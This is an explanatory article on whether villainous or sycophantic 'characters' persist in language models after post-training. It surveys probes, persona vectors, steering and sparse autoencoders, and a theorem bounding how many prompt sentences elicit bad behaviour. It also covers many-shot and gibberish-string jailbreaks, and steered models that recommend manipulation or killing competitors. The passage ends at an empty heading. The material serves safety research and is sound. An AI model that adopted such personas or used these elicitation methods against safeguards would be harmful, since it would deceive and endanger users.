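# Persistence of character representations in language models after post-training

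## How do researchers find a character inside a language model?

Developers first train a large language model, which is a neural network, to predict what comes next in a text. The training text includes the speech of villains in novels, doctors on advice sites, politicians, cranks on web forums and robots in science fiction, and a model that predicts all of them well can also continue the speech of any of them. A simulated speaker with consistent traits is called a character, or in many papers a "persona". Developers then train the model further to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant, and to avoid others, such as an adviser who means the user harm. The characters that this later training is meant to prevent are the model's disfavored characters.

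Post-training clearly changes what a model writes, but its effect on characters other than the assistant is harder to determine. Researchers can still find patterns of activity in finished assistants that correspond to disfavored characters, and when they strengthen such a pattern, the model often behaves like that character. The model may still be able to become that character under the right conditions, or it may only know what the character is like, as a crime novelist knows what murderers are like. Choosing between these interpretations depends a good deal on what researchers do to a model to find a character in it.

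### Before and after post-training

A base model is a model that has only learned to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a short story. In the story, a man's ex-colleague asks him to help her get a job that he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like that, a model needs some representation of what both characters want and what one of them is hiding.

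Post-training is all the training that follows the prediction stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it by method. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Developers can run this as reinforcement learning against a second model that scores answers, or use direct preference optimization (DPO), a shortcut that trains on the comparisons directly. A further round of reinforcement learning then uses tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Preference training is the part that shows the model answers to avoid, so much of the pressure against disfavored characters probably comes from it.

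Lambert shows the overall effect of post-training with a single prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida, John McCain and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models had the fact available, but they respond as different speakers.

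### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running list is called the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer are the token's activations there. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe it as a vector that moves within one high-dimensional space as the layers update it.

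Researchers look for characters in a model's activation space because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a high-level concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Lambert traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system that turned words into vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction that stands for furriness. If an activation reaches far along that direction, the model represents its input as furry. The projection measures how far the activation reaches. To calculate it, researchers multiply the activation and the direction number by number, add up the products, and divide by the direction's length.

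The hypothesis has a lot of evidence behind it, but it doesn't cover every case. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists linear directions for sentiment, refusal and much else, but also a clear case of a representation that needs more than one dimension. A character could in principle need more than one too, though most researchers who study characters assume it doesn't and look for a single linear direction.

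### Probes

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. To build one for villainy, they would collect passages with a villain speaking and passages with someone kind speaking, run them through the model, and save the activations from one layer. They would then fit a set of weights, one per number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for villains and low for the others. If the weights also separate passages not used in the fitting, villainy can be decoded from that layer.

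Probes have detected quite abstract properties. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a probe by Marks and Tegmark that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes for emotion performed equally well on base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. So a probe that works on an assistant may well be detecting something that was present before post-training.

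A probe needs only recordings of the model's internal activations. These can be made while the model reads a villain's lines, without it writing any, and the probe doesn't change the model's behavior. A successful probe therefore shows that information about the character can be read from the activations, but it gives much less evidence about whether the model uses that information.

### Persona vectors

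Researchers usually derive a persona vector from text that the model has written in character. Runjin Chen and colleagues published the standard method in 2025, and most later work uses it. Its input is the name of a trait and a short description. *Persona vectors* (2025) is Anthropic's own summary of the method, and some of the practical details below come from *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a write-up on DeepLearning.AI.

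1. A separate model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes pairs of contrasting system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions, for instance about how people should treat animals.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, ten times each.
3. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers discard answers that failed to take on the part. The usual cutoff is 50. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen's procedure, applies it to coherence as well.
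4. For each answer that survives, the researchers average the activations over its tokens at a given layer. They average again over all the trait-showing answers and over all the opposite ones, and subtract the second average from the first.

The persona vector is the difference between the two means. Whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as English grammar or the topic of animals, appears in both averages and mostly cancels. The calculation gives one vector per layer, and Chen's team kept the one with the strongest effect on behavior. That choice is sensible for engineering, but it means that a published persona vector is the best performer out of a few dozen candidates.

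The test of a vector is steering: adding it to the activations while the model writes. In its plainest form the rule is

h → h + c · v / ‖v‖

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the persona vector, ‖v‖ is its length, and c sets how hard to push. Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector, which has the same direction and length one.

In an invented example with three numbers per activation instead of thousands, the activations for a villain's answers average (2, 1, 0) and those for a kind adviser's average (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, 0, −1). The middle number is 0 because both averages have a 1 there, which may reflect that both characters are giving advice. The length of v is √5, or about 2.24, so the unit vector is roughly (0.89, 0, −0.45). For an ordinary question, the assistant's activation is (0.2, 1, 0.9).

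| Activation (invented) | Values | Projection onto v |
|---|---|---|
| Villain mean | (2, 1, 0) | 1.79 |
| Kind-adviser mean | (0, 1, 1) | −0.45 |
| Assistant by default | (0.2, 1, 0.9) | −0.22 |
| Assistant after adding two unit vectors | (1.99, 1, 0.01) | 1.78 |

The assistant's default activation is close to the kind adviser mean. Adding two unit vectors moves it almost exactly to the villain mean, without changing the question or the network's weights. The same numbers could provide a crude probe that classifies any activation above 0.67, the halfway point between the two means, as a villain. In a real model, the default activation also differs from the villain mean in thousands of other ways, and steering may produce an activation that no villainous answer ever produced.

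Papers differ in how they measure the push, so their coefficients can't be compared directly. Chen's team multiplied v without dividing it by its length, so a coefficient of 1 adds the whole average gap between the two sets of answers. The push in the example would have a coefficient of 0.89 on that scale. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, scale the unit vector by the typical size of an activation in the model they are steering, because that size varies a lot during training.

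### What Chen and colleagues found

Chen's team tested two small open chat models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They mainly studied evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), but also ran experiments on optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor.

Lambert describes steering a model toward "evil" at different strengths. At a coefficient of 0.5, the model's advice became slightly less ethical but stayed mostly helpful. At 1.5 it recommended manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it wrote extreme, harmful material with apparent enthusiasm. A coefficient of 2.5 shifts the model by two and a half times the average gap between evil and non-evil answers, well beyond what the evil prompts typically produced by themselves. Steering with the other vectors produced flattery and invented facts, which similarly increased with the coefficient. Subtracting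 a vector reduced its trait but somewhat lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Later work has found that trait expression changes fairly smoothly with steering strength, within limits. Lambert reports a study by Feng and colleagues, who extracted ten vectors, two for each of psychology's "Big Five" personality dimensions. For nine of the ten, a linear relationship with the steering coefficient explained more than 94% of the variation in measured personality score. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), by contrast, trait expression peaked at moderate strengths and then fell, while the text became steadily less coherent.

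Chen's team also used the vectors for monitoring. They wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. High projections onto the "evil" vector tended to be followed by evil answers. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a similar test with five system prompts at each of five levels of a trait, in which projections rose roughly in line with the level.

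These results are decent evidence that the vectors correspond to something real inside the models. However, both models had already gone through post-training, and the researchers got the answers behind the "evil" vector by instructing a well-behaved assistant to be evil. The method can therefore only work on a model that will still play the part when told to. Anyone who extracts an "evil" vector this way has already seen the model write as the character, and the vector adds information about where the model represents that character and a way to adjust it. Strictly speaking, the vector represents an assistant being evil on request, which may or may not match the internal state of a model that turned malicious without being asked.

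The recipe fails when the assistant refuses to play the character. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried it on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write anything in character once the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. That left them with no positive examples from which to compute a vector. This was a failure of sampling, and it doesn't show that the model lacks such a direction. The recipe also doesn't suit base models, which haven't learned to follow system prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead described a third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm...") and had the base model continue a story about what Alex would do.

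A character also involves more than a single trait. Evil is a trait, while a malicious adviser has that trait along with a manner, some expertise and a set of aims. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied much the same method to 275 whole roles, from *gamer* to *oracle*, with 1,200 answers for each. A judge model separated answers in which the model fully took on the role from those in which it still called itself an AI but borrowed some of the role's attributes. Chen's 0-to-100 trait score doesn't record that difference, though partly adopting a role is surely weaker evidence of a character than adopting it fully.

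### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and persona vectors both start from a trait that somebody thought to name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from unlabeled activations, usually millions of them. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of directions from a large stock:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a learned direction, called a latent, and each a measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalizes the SAE for reconstructing h inaccurately and for using many directions at once, so almost all of the a's are zero for any given token.

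In the invented example, an SAE might learn one latent along each of the three coordinates. The villain mean (2, 1, 0) would then be twice the first latent plus the second, and the kind adviser's mean (0, 1, 1) would be the second plus the third. Training doesn't label the latents, so researchers collect the passages on which each is most active and look for what they share. If the first latent is active on threats and cruel advice, they might label it "malice". The second is active for both speakers and probably relates to giving advice. A persona vector would have merged the first and third latents, which the SAE keeps separate, into a single direction from kindness to malice.

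Researchers can steer with a latent as they would with a persona vector, by adding its direction to the residual stream. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and others on latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These latents activate strongly on passages in which people behave that way, and adding them to a chat model's activations makes the assistant do the same. Marks and colleagues also note that an SAE trained on a base model usually still works on its post-trained version, so researchers can compare the model before and after post-training. A latent's label can mislead, because it is someone's summary of the examples that activate the latent most strongly. A latent named "villain" might respond to villains, to fiction about villains, or to a certain kind of menacing prose.

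### Existing, active and causal

When a paper reports that a model "has" an evil direction, it may mean any of several things, and they need different evidence.

There may be a direction in the model's activations that consistently separates one sort of character from another. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) has a good test of this. For each of 388 traits, the researchers paired characters rated highest on the trait with characters rated lowest, and computed a separate direction from each pair. Directions from different pairs for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for randomly chosen directions belonging to different traits. So the direction depends mostly on the trait, and only partly on the characters used to compute it. However, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that the vector for the same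 trait also varies somewhat with the character the model is playing.

A direction can exist in a model without being active. To tell whether it is active, researchers can check whether the projection rises on particular prompts, such as a request for a recipe or for help with a quarrel. In the invented example it doesn't, since the assistant's projection is −0.22, far below the villain's 1.79. Chen's monitoring results do show activity, but the high readings for "evil" went with system prompts that encouraged evil, so they provide little evidence about what happens with ordinary questions.

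Finally, the direction may be causal, so that changing it changes what the model writes. Researchers can show this only by intervening, for example by steering, and the result applies to the steering strength they chose. Zeng and colleagues distinguish the effect of steering from what the model does without it. They call a trait "natural" if a judge gives the unsteered model at least 70 out of 100 for it and strong steering adds no more than 10 points. They call a trait "steerable" if the unsteered model doesn't express it strongly (a score below 70) and steering adds at least 10 points.

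A direction can also become active without the model behaving like the character. If a user asks for a summary of *Othello*, a villain direction might well become active while the model processes Iago's lines, even if the summary is harmless. An alarm set on that projection would go off because the model was processing text about a villain. Steering along the same direction might still make the assistant nasty, but at a strength that no play or user would produce.

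## What separates knowing about a character from being able to play it?

Whatever theory of post-training we hold, we should expect a probe to find some trace of a malicious adviser in a finished assistant's activations, because the assistant needs to know about such characters to do its work. An assistant that sorts email needs some idea of how con artists write in order to recognize a scam. It may also have to summarize a thriller or write a murderer's lines for a novelist. Refusing takes the same kind of knowledge, because a model that couldn't tell harmful advice from harmless advice couldn't identify which requests to refuse.

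The disagreement is about whether the model has kept anything more than knowledge about the character. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. A drama critic can describe an actor's technique in detail and still act badly.

This distinction is harder to draw for a language model, because it describes and acts by writing text. A base model can continue the speech of any character it predicts well, so for it, knowing how a character talks is hardly different from talking like that character. Post-training separates the two by giving the model a turn in the conversation that belongs to the assistant. The model may then write excellent threats for a character in a story and never threaten the user. Villains in stories are a borderline case, but it makes sense to count writing them as knowledge as long as the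 assistant is still telling the story. The model plays the villain when it answers the user or takes actions as the villain.

### Four grades of support

In probability theory, the "support" of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. That meaning is no use for characters. A language model gives each possible next token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

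p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability after every prompt, and so does every text. A token that scores 20 points below the favorite is about 480 million times less likely, but it is still possible. By this standard every model supports every character, along with every possible misprint of the phone book. (Many systems discard unlikely tokens before choosing one, which does create real zeros, but anyone who runs the model can switch that off.)

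It is more useful to grade a model's support for a character by what it takes to bring the character out:

1. Description only: the model can recognize the character, describe it and predict what it would do, but it won't speak as the character unless someone teaches it to from scratch.
2. After an edit: the model plays the character if someone changes its activations or weights, but no prompt is enough.
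3. When prompted: the right text in the conversation is enough, whether that is a one-line instruction or hundreds of examples.
4. Unasked: the model sometimes plays the character in response to ordinary requests.

Support for a character after an edit is the hardest kind to judge. With enough training, a model can learn almost any character, even one that is new to it, so a successful edit is evidence of an existing character only if it is much smaller than the edit needed to build that character from nothing. Philosophers face a similar problem with dispositions such as fragility. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though the foam keeps it from breaking when dropped. A plastic cup isn't fragile just because a factory could melt it down and mold something brittle. Post-training may mask a character as foam masks fragility, in which case steering partly removes the mask. Steering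 may also be closer to remolding the cup, and the resulting text could look the same in both cases.

A weak performance can also have more than one cause. *R²A* (2026), a paper on getting models to adopt useful personas, distinguishes selecting a persona from expressing it in behavior. A model might select the villain but write him badly, and a judge who scores only the text would rate it low on villainy.

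### Prior odds and evidence

An idealized model called a mixture makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose a language model contains exactly two speakers, the assistant and a villain, and continues a text as whichever of them probably wrote it so far. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the villain after a prompt = prior odds × (probability that the villain would produce the prompt / probability that the assistant would)

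Post-training lowers the prior odds of the villain over the assistant, which are the odds before the model has read anything. If each sentence of a hostile prompt is ten times as likely to come from the villain as from the assistant, each sentence multiplies those odds by ten.

| Prior odds of the villain | After one sentence | After three sentences | Sentences needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
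| 1 to 20 | 1 to 2 | 50 to 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

A determined user can bring out the villain with a short paragraph if its prior odds are one to a million, but can't bring it out at all if its prior is zero. These two models are hard to distinguish using ordinary prompts. Someone who sent 10,000 neutral prompts to the one-in-a-million model would have about a 1% chance of seeing the villain even once. They would need about three million prompts without a single appearance to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million. Real prompts are also rarely neutral. A polite question about tax returns is evidence for the assistant, so it lowers the villain's odds further.

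Even if a model assigns a villain character a prior of zero, the assistant can still produce a villainous sentence, because the softmax gives it some tiny chance of doing so. The assistant should then go back to normal in the next sentence. If the villain's prior is above zero, however, the first villainous sentence is evidence that the villain is speaking, so more should follow. One sensible test is therefore to write the opening of a villain's answer and see whether the model continues in character.

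Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this picture into a set of theorems. They write the model's distribution over texts as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A further number, β, is a lower bound on how strongly a typical sentence from P₋ favors P₋ over P₊, measured in natural logarithms. In the example above β would be ln 10, or about 2.3. They score behavior from −1 to +1 and prove that some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of a bad level, γ, that holds for P₋ after any prompt. The prompt needs at most this many sentences:

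(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

With α at one in a million and ε at 0.1, that comes to 7.6 sentences. Six of them bring the odds to even, and the rest make the bad component dominant. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, an attacker needs only three more sentences if post-training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer. Conversations are somewhat safer than single prompts because the assistant's refusals stay in the conversation as evidence for the assistant character, which the user has to outweigh.

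Wolf's team tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly on agreeableness and used it as a stand-in. They then fed text written by the copy to the original chat model. Their fit predicted that the chat model would switch to the bad behavior after about three sentences, and it switched at around that length. An aligning prompt placed at the start delayed the switch by about one sentence. The estimate of β was five times smaller for the base model than for the chat model, so post-training may have made the bad behavior rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. Wolf and colleagues leave that as a conjecture, which seems right because both estimates rest on the stand-in.

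### Where real models depart from the mixture

Writing a model as a mixture assumes very little, because anyone can divide a distribution over texts into a worse-behaved part and a better-behaved part. The theorem depends on further assumptions, mainly that the bad part stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good part. Post-training might leave only fragments, such as a cruel phrase or a piece of bad advice, without any speaker who remains cruel for a whole conversation. The theorem wouldn't apply then, even though every cruel sentence still had a positive probability.

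Evidence also adds up more slowly in real models. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions in character. Each question asked whether a statement was something the assistant would say, and the answers matched a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian or one of two kinds of nihilist. The matching answer was "No" half the time, so the model couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with Wolf's, their formula is

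log odds of the character = b + g·N^(1−d) + a·m

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, g is the strength of the first example, and d is a discount on later ones. In the last term, which covers steering, m is the strength of the push and a is its effect per unit. The formula predicted the model's answers at steering strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98.

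If d is zero, this is the ideal mixture. If d is 0.5 (an invented value) and the first example multiplies the odds by ten, a villain that starts at one to a million needs 36 examples to reach even odds, whereas the ideal mixture needs six. Steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, so it has the same effect as a change in the prior. Steering that multiplied the odds by 1,000 would move the villain to one in a thousand, and nine examples would then be enough. On this account, support after an edit and support when prompted lie on the same scale, so a researcher can use more steering to make up for fewer examples, or the reverse. The relationship broke down when the steering was too strong, and steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues point out that if a model doesn't represent a concept at all, no amount of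 steering will bring it out.

To answer correctly in their experiment, the model only had to recognize which statements a psychopath would endorse and notice that the examples followed that pattern, so the result doesn't show that the model became a psychopath. They found similar curves in a task with no character, where the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, negative and neutral sentences about finance. The formula probably describes how models pick up patterns from examples in general. Yes-or-no answers also can't show whether a model that endorses a psychopath's opinions would give advice like one.

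### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply the same Bayesian reasoning to training itself. In their persona selection model, published in February 2026, the base model has learned a distribution over characters, so it has many hypotheses about who "the Assistant" in a dialogue might be, including helpful, rude and manipulative characters. Each post-training example is evidence, which adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted the trained answer and takes it from the others. The result is still a distribution, and the prompt updates it again when someone uses the model. For instance, some jailbreaks contain hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues explain these examples as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

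On this view, post-training makes a malicious Assistant improbable without deleting it, so the model should still play one given enough evidence. The theory allows for new skills, such as the syntax for calling software tools, which no character in the pre-training text knew how to use. But it doesn't specify the prior odds of any particular character, and most of the results it explains predate it.

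Marks and colleagues' interpretability evidence comes largely from representations that the Assistant shares with characters in stories. An SAE latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, labeled "inner conflict", is active when the model faces an ethical dilemma and on stories about people who face one. A latent in Claude Opus 4.5 for "holding back one's true thoughts" is active when the model fails to reveal information it has and on stories about people who conceal their feelings. A third, for panic, is active in Claude 3.5 Haiku when someone threatens to shut the model down and on descriptions of people panicking.

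These examples are more direct evidence about knowing and playing than an ordinary probe result, because the same latent is active when the model reads about a state and when its own character is in a situation that would produce it. *Whether, Not Which* offers weaker support. It treats the equal accuracy of emotion probes on base and instruction-tuned models as direct evidence for persona selection, but a model that had kept only its knowledge of emotions would give the same result. Marks and colleagues caution that, in all such evidence, representations kept from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, in which case researchers would overestimate the share of old ones. Post-training does create new representations, including some for refusal, although one study they cite put new ones at under 1% of the total.

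It is unclear how much of an assistant's behavior the theory explains. In the operating system view, at one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and only its characters have goals. In the "shoggoth" view, at the other extreme and named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In an intermediate view, the network has a simple router that chooses between characters. For example, such a network might have two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. If developers trained the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject came up. This would look like lying to a user, although neither character had lied, so a bad answer can come from the choice of character rather than from a bad character.

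Marks and colleagues also report results that don't fit a pure mixture of characters. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The same post-trained model always changed the subject when given the start of a recipe for anthrax, even outside a dialogue. Post-training had evidently affected what the model would write for other speakers, as well as which character it plays as the Assistant.

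This complicates any test for villains. If a model avoids certain content no matter who is speaking, its failure to speak as a poisoner may come from something like a content filter, and it could still represent the poisoner in other respects. A test can also make the opposite error and detect a villain that isn't there. Researchers have used optimization to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests. No villain would write such a string, so it is hard to see the resulting compliance as evidence about character. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit something like a bug in the network that corrupts its portrayal of the Assistant.

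### Removing the behavior without the knowledge

In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) accept that post-training leaves other characters in the weights, but they separate a character's way of responding from knowledge about the character. They aim to remove only the way of responding, so that an edited model can still describe a sycophant but can't easily act like one. This requires a definition of success that doesn't depend on what the model knows.

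Let p be a character, C(p) the set of system prompts that describe p and ask the model to be it, and X(p) the set of questions that give it a chance to show. A score between 0 and 1 measures how strongly an answer expresses p. For a system prompt c and a question x, let E(c, x) be the average score over the answers that the model might give. The character p is ε-inaccessible in the model if

E(c, x) ≤ ε for every c in C(p) and every x in X(p)

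If ε is 0.05, no request to be the villain may produce an average villainy score above 0.05 on any relevant question. Because the limit is on an average, a model could meet it and still give a fully malicious answer one time in twenty. The limit also applies to every such request, and nobody can try them all, so an experiment can show that a character is accessible but can only make it plausible that it isn't.

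The definition corresponds fairly closely to a lack of support when prompted. It covers system prompts that ask for the character but not steering or retraining, so a character could be ε-inaccessible and still come back after either. By Wolf's theorem, if the bad component has any weight and C(p) includes prompts of any length and style, some prompt should bring the behavior back. Inaccessibility would then require removing the component or limiting what counts as a prompt.

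The main objection to separating knowledge of a character from the ability to play it is that knowledge sometimes turns into behavior without practice. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". The training included no examples of Pangolin answering anyone, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. If this also works for malice, a model that can describe a villain and is willing to take a part can play the villain, and the edit would have to break the link between description and performance. But answering in German is much easier to infer from a description than a malicious adviser's judgment about whom to deceive and when, so the example is limited evidence about malice.

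Philosophical work on representation gives a more careful way to state what an "evil" direction is for. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that part of a language model represents a property if its activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform some task, and the part can also misrepresent the property. On her account, whether a part represents a property is always relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and therefore less explanatory.

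For characters, it helps to specify which task a representation is used for. A model might use information about malice to decide which requests to refuse, but not to write its answers. The direction carrying that information would then represent malice for refusing requests but not for speaking maliciously. To find out which tasks depend on the information, researchers have to remove it and see what the model does worse.

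### What each reading predicts

The two readings of a persisting representation lead to different expectations in four kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | The model can still play the character | The model only knows about the character |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Enough evidence in the prompt brings out the whole character, including traits the prompt never showed | The model describes the character, refuses, or copies only the traits in the examples |
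| Steering | A moderate push produces coherent behavior in character, and random pushes of the same size don't | The model writes more about such characters, or turns incoherent before it speaks as one |
| Retraining | A few examples restore the character across many topics | The character takes about as long to learn as one known only from descriptions |
| Removal | Deleting the representation makes the character harder to bring out | Deleting it harms recognition and description, and has little effect on how the model speaks |

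When prompting succeeds, it clearly shows that the model can play the character, because the model is speaking as the character and nothing in it has changed. Failure is less informative, as the anthrax recipe and the one-in-a-million villain illustrate. With steering, the strongest evidence is probably that the character appears in situations unlike those the researchers used to compute the vector. For example, if they computed the vector from cruel opinions about animals and the steered model also cheats in a negotiation, the model has produced more than the original pattern.

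The Pangolin result suggests that a model's knowledge about a character by itself makes the character easier to train, so a villain that returns after 20 retraining examples may not have been there all along. A fair test compares the villain with a character of similar complexity that the model has read about but never seen speak. If that character also appears after 20 examples, the villain's quick return is weak evidence about what remained after post-training.

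Deleting a direction from a model is the most direct test of whether knowing about a character and playing it depend on the same parts of the network. If the model gets worse both at spotting manipulation and at manipulating when told to, the two abilities probably share that direction. If it stops manipulating but still spots manipulation as well as before, the abilities are at least partly separate, and developers could remove the character without making the assistant naive about manipulation. Li and colleagues attempted this kind of removal in their unlearning experiments.

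## Do persona vectors from before post-training still work afterwards?

If post-training leaves a model's other characters in place, a persona vector computed before post-training should still work after it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points in training. Researchers can compute a vector from an early checkpoint and add it to a late one. The study used 17 checkpoints from pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, and four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

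### The first usable vectors

Each checkpoint continued 20 situations under five descriptions of Alex, and the researchers filtered the continuations with a judge model, much as Chen's team did. The researchers then steered the same checkpoint on 20 new situations with no description of Alex and measured how much the trait score rose. The steering vector was usually half as large as a typical activation.

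After 4 or 8 billion tokens of training, the model's continuations weren't coherent or in character often enough to extract a vector. Vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness first worked at 12.6 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pre-training according to the paper. Steering with them raised evil by 9.7 points, sycophancy by 12.1 and impoliteness by 16.9. The humor vector began working later, and its effect reached only 5.3 points by the end. The directions may have formed before they could be detected, because the method needs fluent text.

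An example from 21 billion tokens illustrates these scores. Given the prompt "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business", the unsteered model wrote that Alex would produce things nobody else could. When steered with the "evil" vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

Steering with any large vector might make a model write strange and unpleasant things, so the researchers ran two controls at five of the checkpoints. One was a random vector of the same size, and the other was a vector recomputed from the same texts as the real one after shuffling their "evil" and "harmless" labels. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of the controls. The shuffled control is stricter because it uses the same activations as the real vector and removes only the connection to the trait. Both controls used the settings for steering a checkpoint with its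 own vector, so they don't cover the later experiments on post-trained models.

The effects also vary widely around their averages. In a separate run on the finished base model, the "evil" vector raised the score by 11.2 points with a standard deviation of 26.5, so most continuations probably stayed near zero while a few scored very high. Results can change sharply between neighboring checkpoints. The effect of the sycophancy vector fell from 36 points to 16 over the last 1% of pre-training, and it seems unlikely that the model changed that much.

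### Transfer to the finished assistant

The researchers then added the base model's vectors to three later versions of OLMo-3: one after SFT, one after DPO, and the final model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. They tested these versions in chat format, so the steered text was the assistant's own turn. This transfer test is more relevant to the assistant's character than the tests on the base model, because the vectors came from text about somebody else, and a direction that the model used only to describe villains wouldn't necessarily affect how the assistant speaks.

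The table gives the rise in trait score, out of 100. A model's "own" vector is computed from the model at that stage.

| Trait | Vector | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Own | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Evil | From base model | 16.5 | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophancy | Own | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Sycophancy | From base model | 16.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
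| Impoliteness | Own | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Impoliteness | From base model | 38.1 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Humor | Own | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| Humor | From base model | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

In the final model, the base model's "evil" vector had more than half the effect of the final model's own "evil" vector. This is decent evidence that the assistant still uses something the base model learned. The shares were lower for impoliteness (47%), sycophancy (35%) and humor (13%). These comparisons are rough, particularly for impoliteness, where the two vectors were applied to different layers at different strengths.

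Vectors from very early in pre-training did much less. The "evil" vector from 12.6 billion tokens raised the final model's score by 0.09 points, which is too small a change to notice when reading the answers. The rise is still statistically significant, probably because the unsteered assistant scores almost exactly zero, so any consistent rise stands out. Impoliteness vectors from roughly the first half of pre-training had no significant effect on the final model, but the earliest sycophancy vector raised its sycophancy score by 4.7 points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that vectors from very early checkpoints still steer the finished model. The sycophancy result supports this conclusion, but the evil result is too small to support it well.

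They repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model whose earliest available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pre-training. Vectors from its finished base model raised sycophancy by 29.8 points and impoliteness by 28.7 in the post-trained version, far more than in OLMo-3. The "evil" vector raised evil by only 4.5 points, compared with 32.0 in the base model. The most clearly disfavored trait therefore transferred worst in Apertus. A researcher who had tested only that trait in Apertus might have concluded that post-training had nearly removed it.

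### Which stage weakens the vectors?

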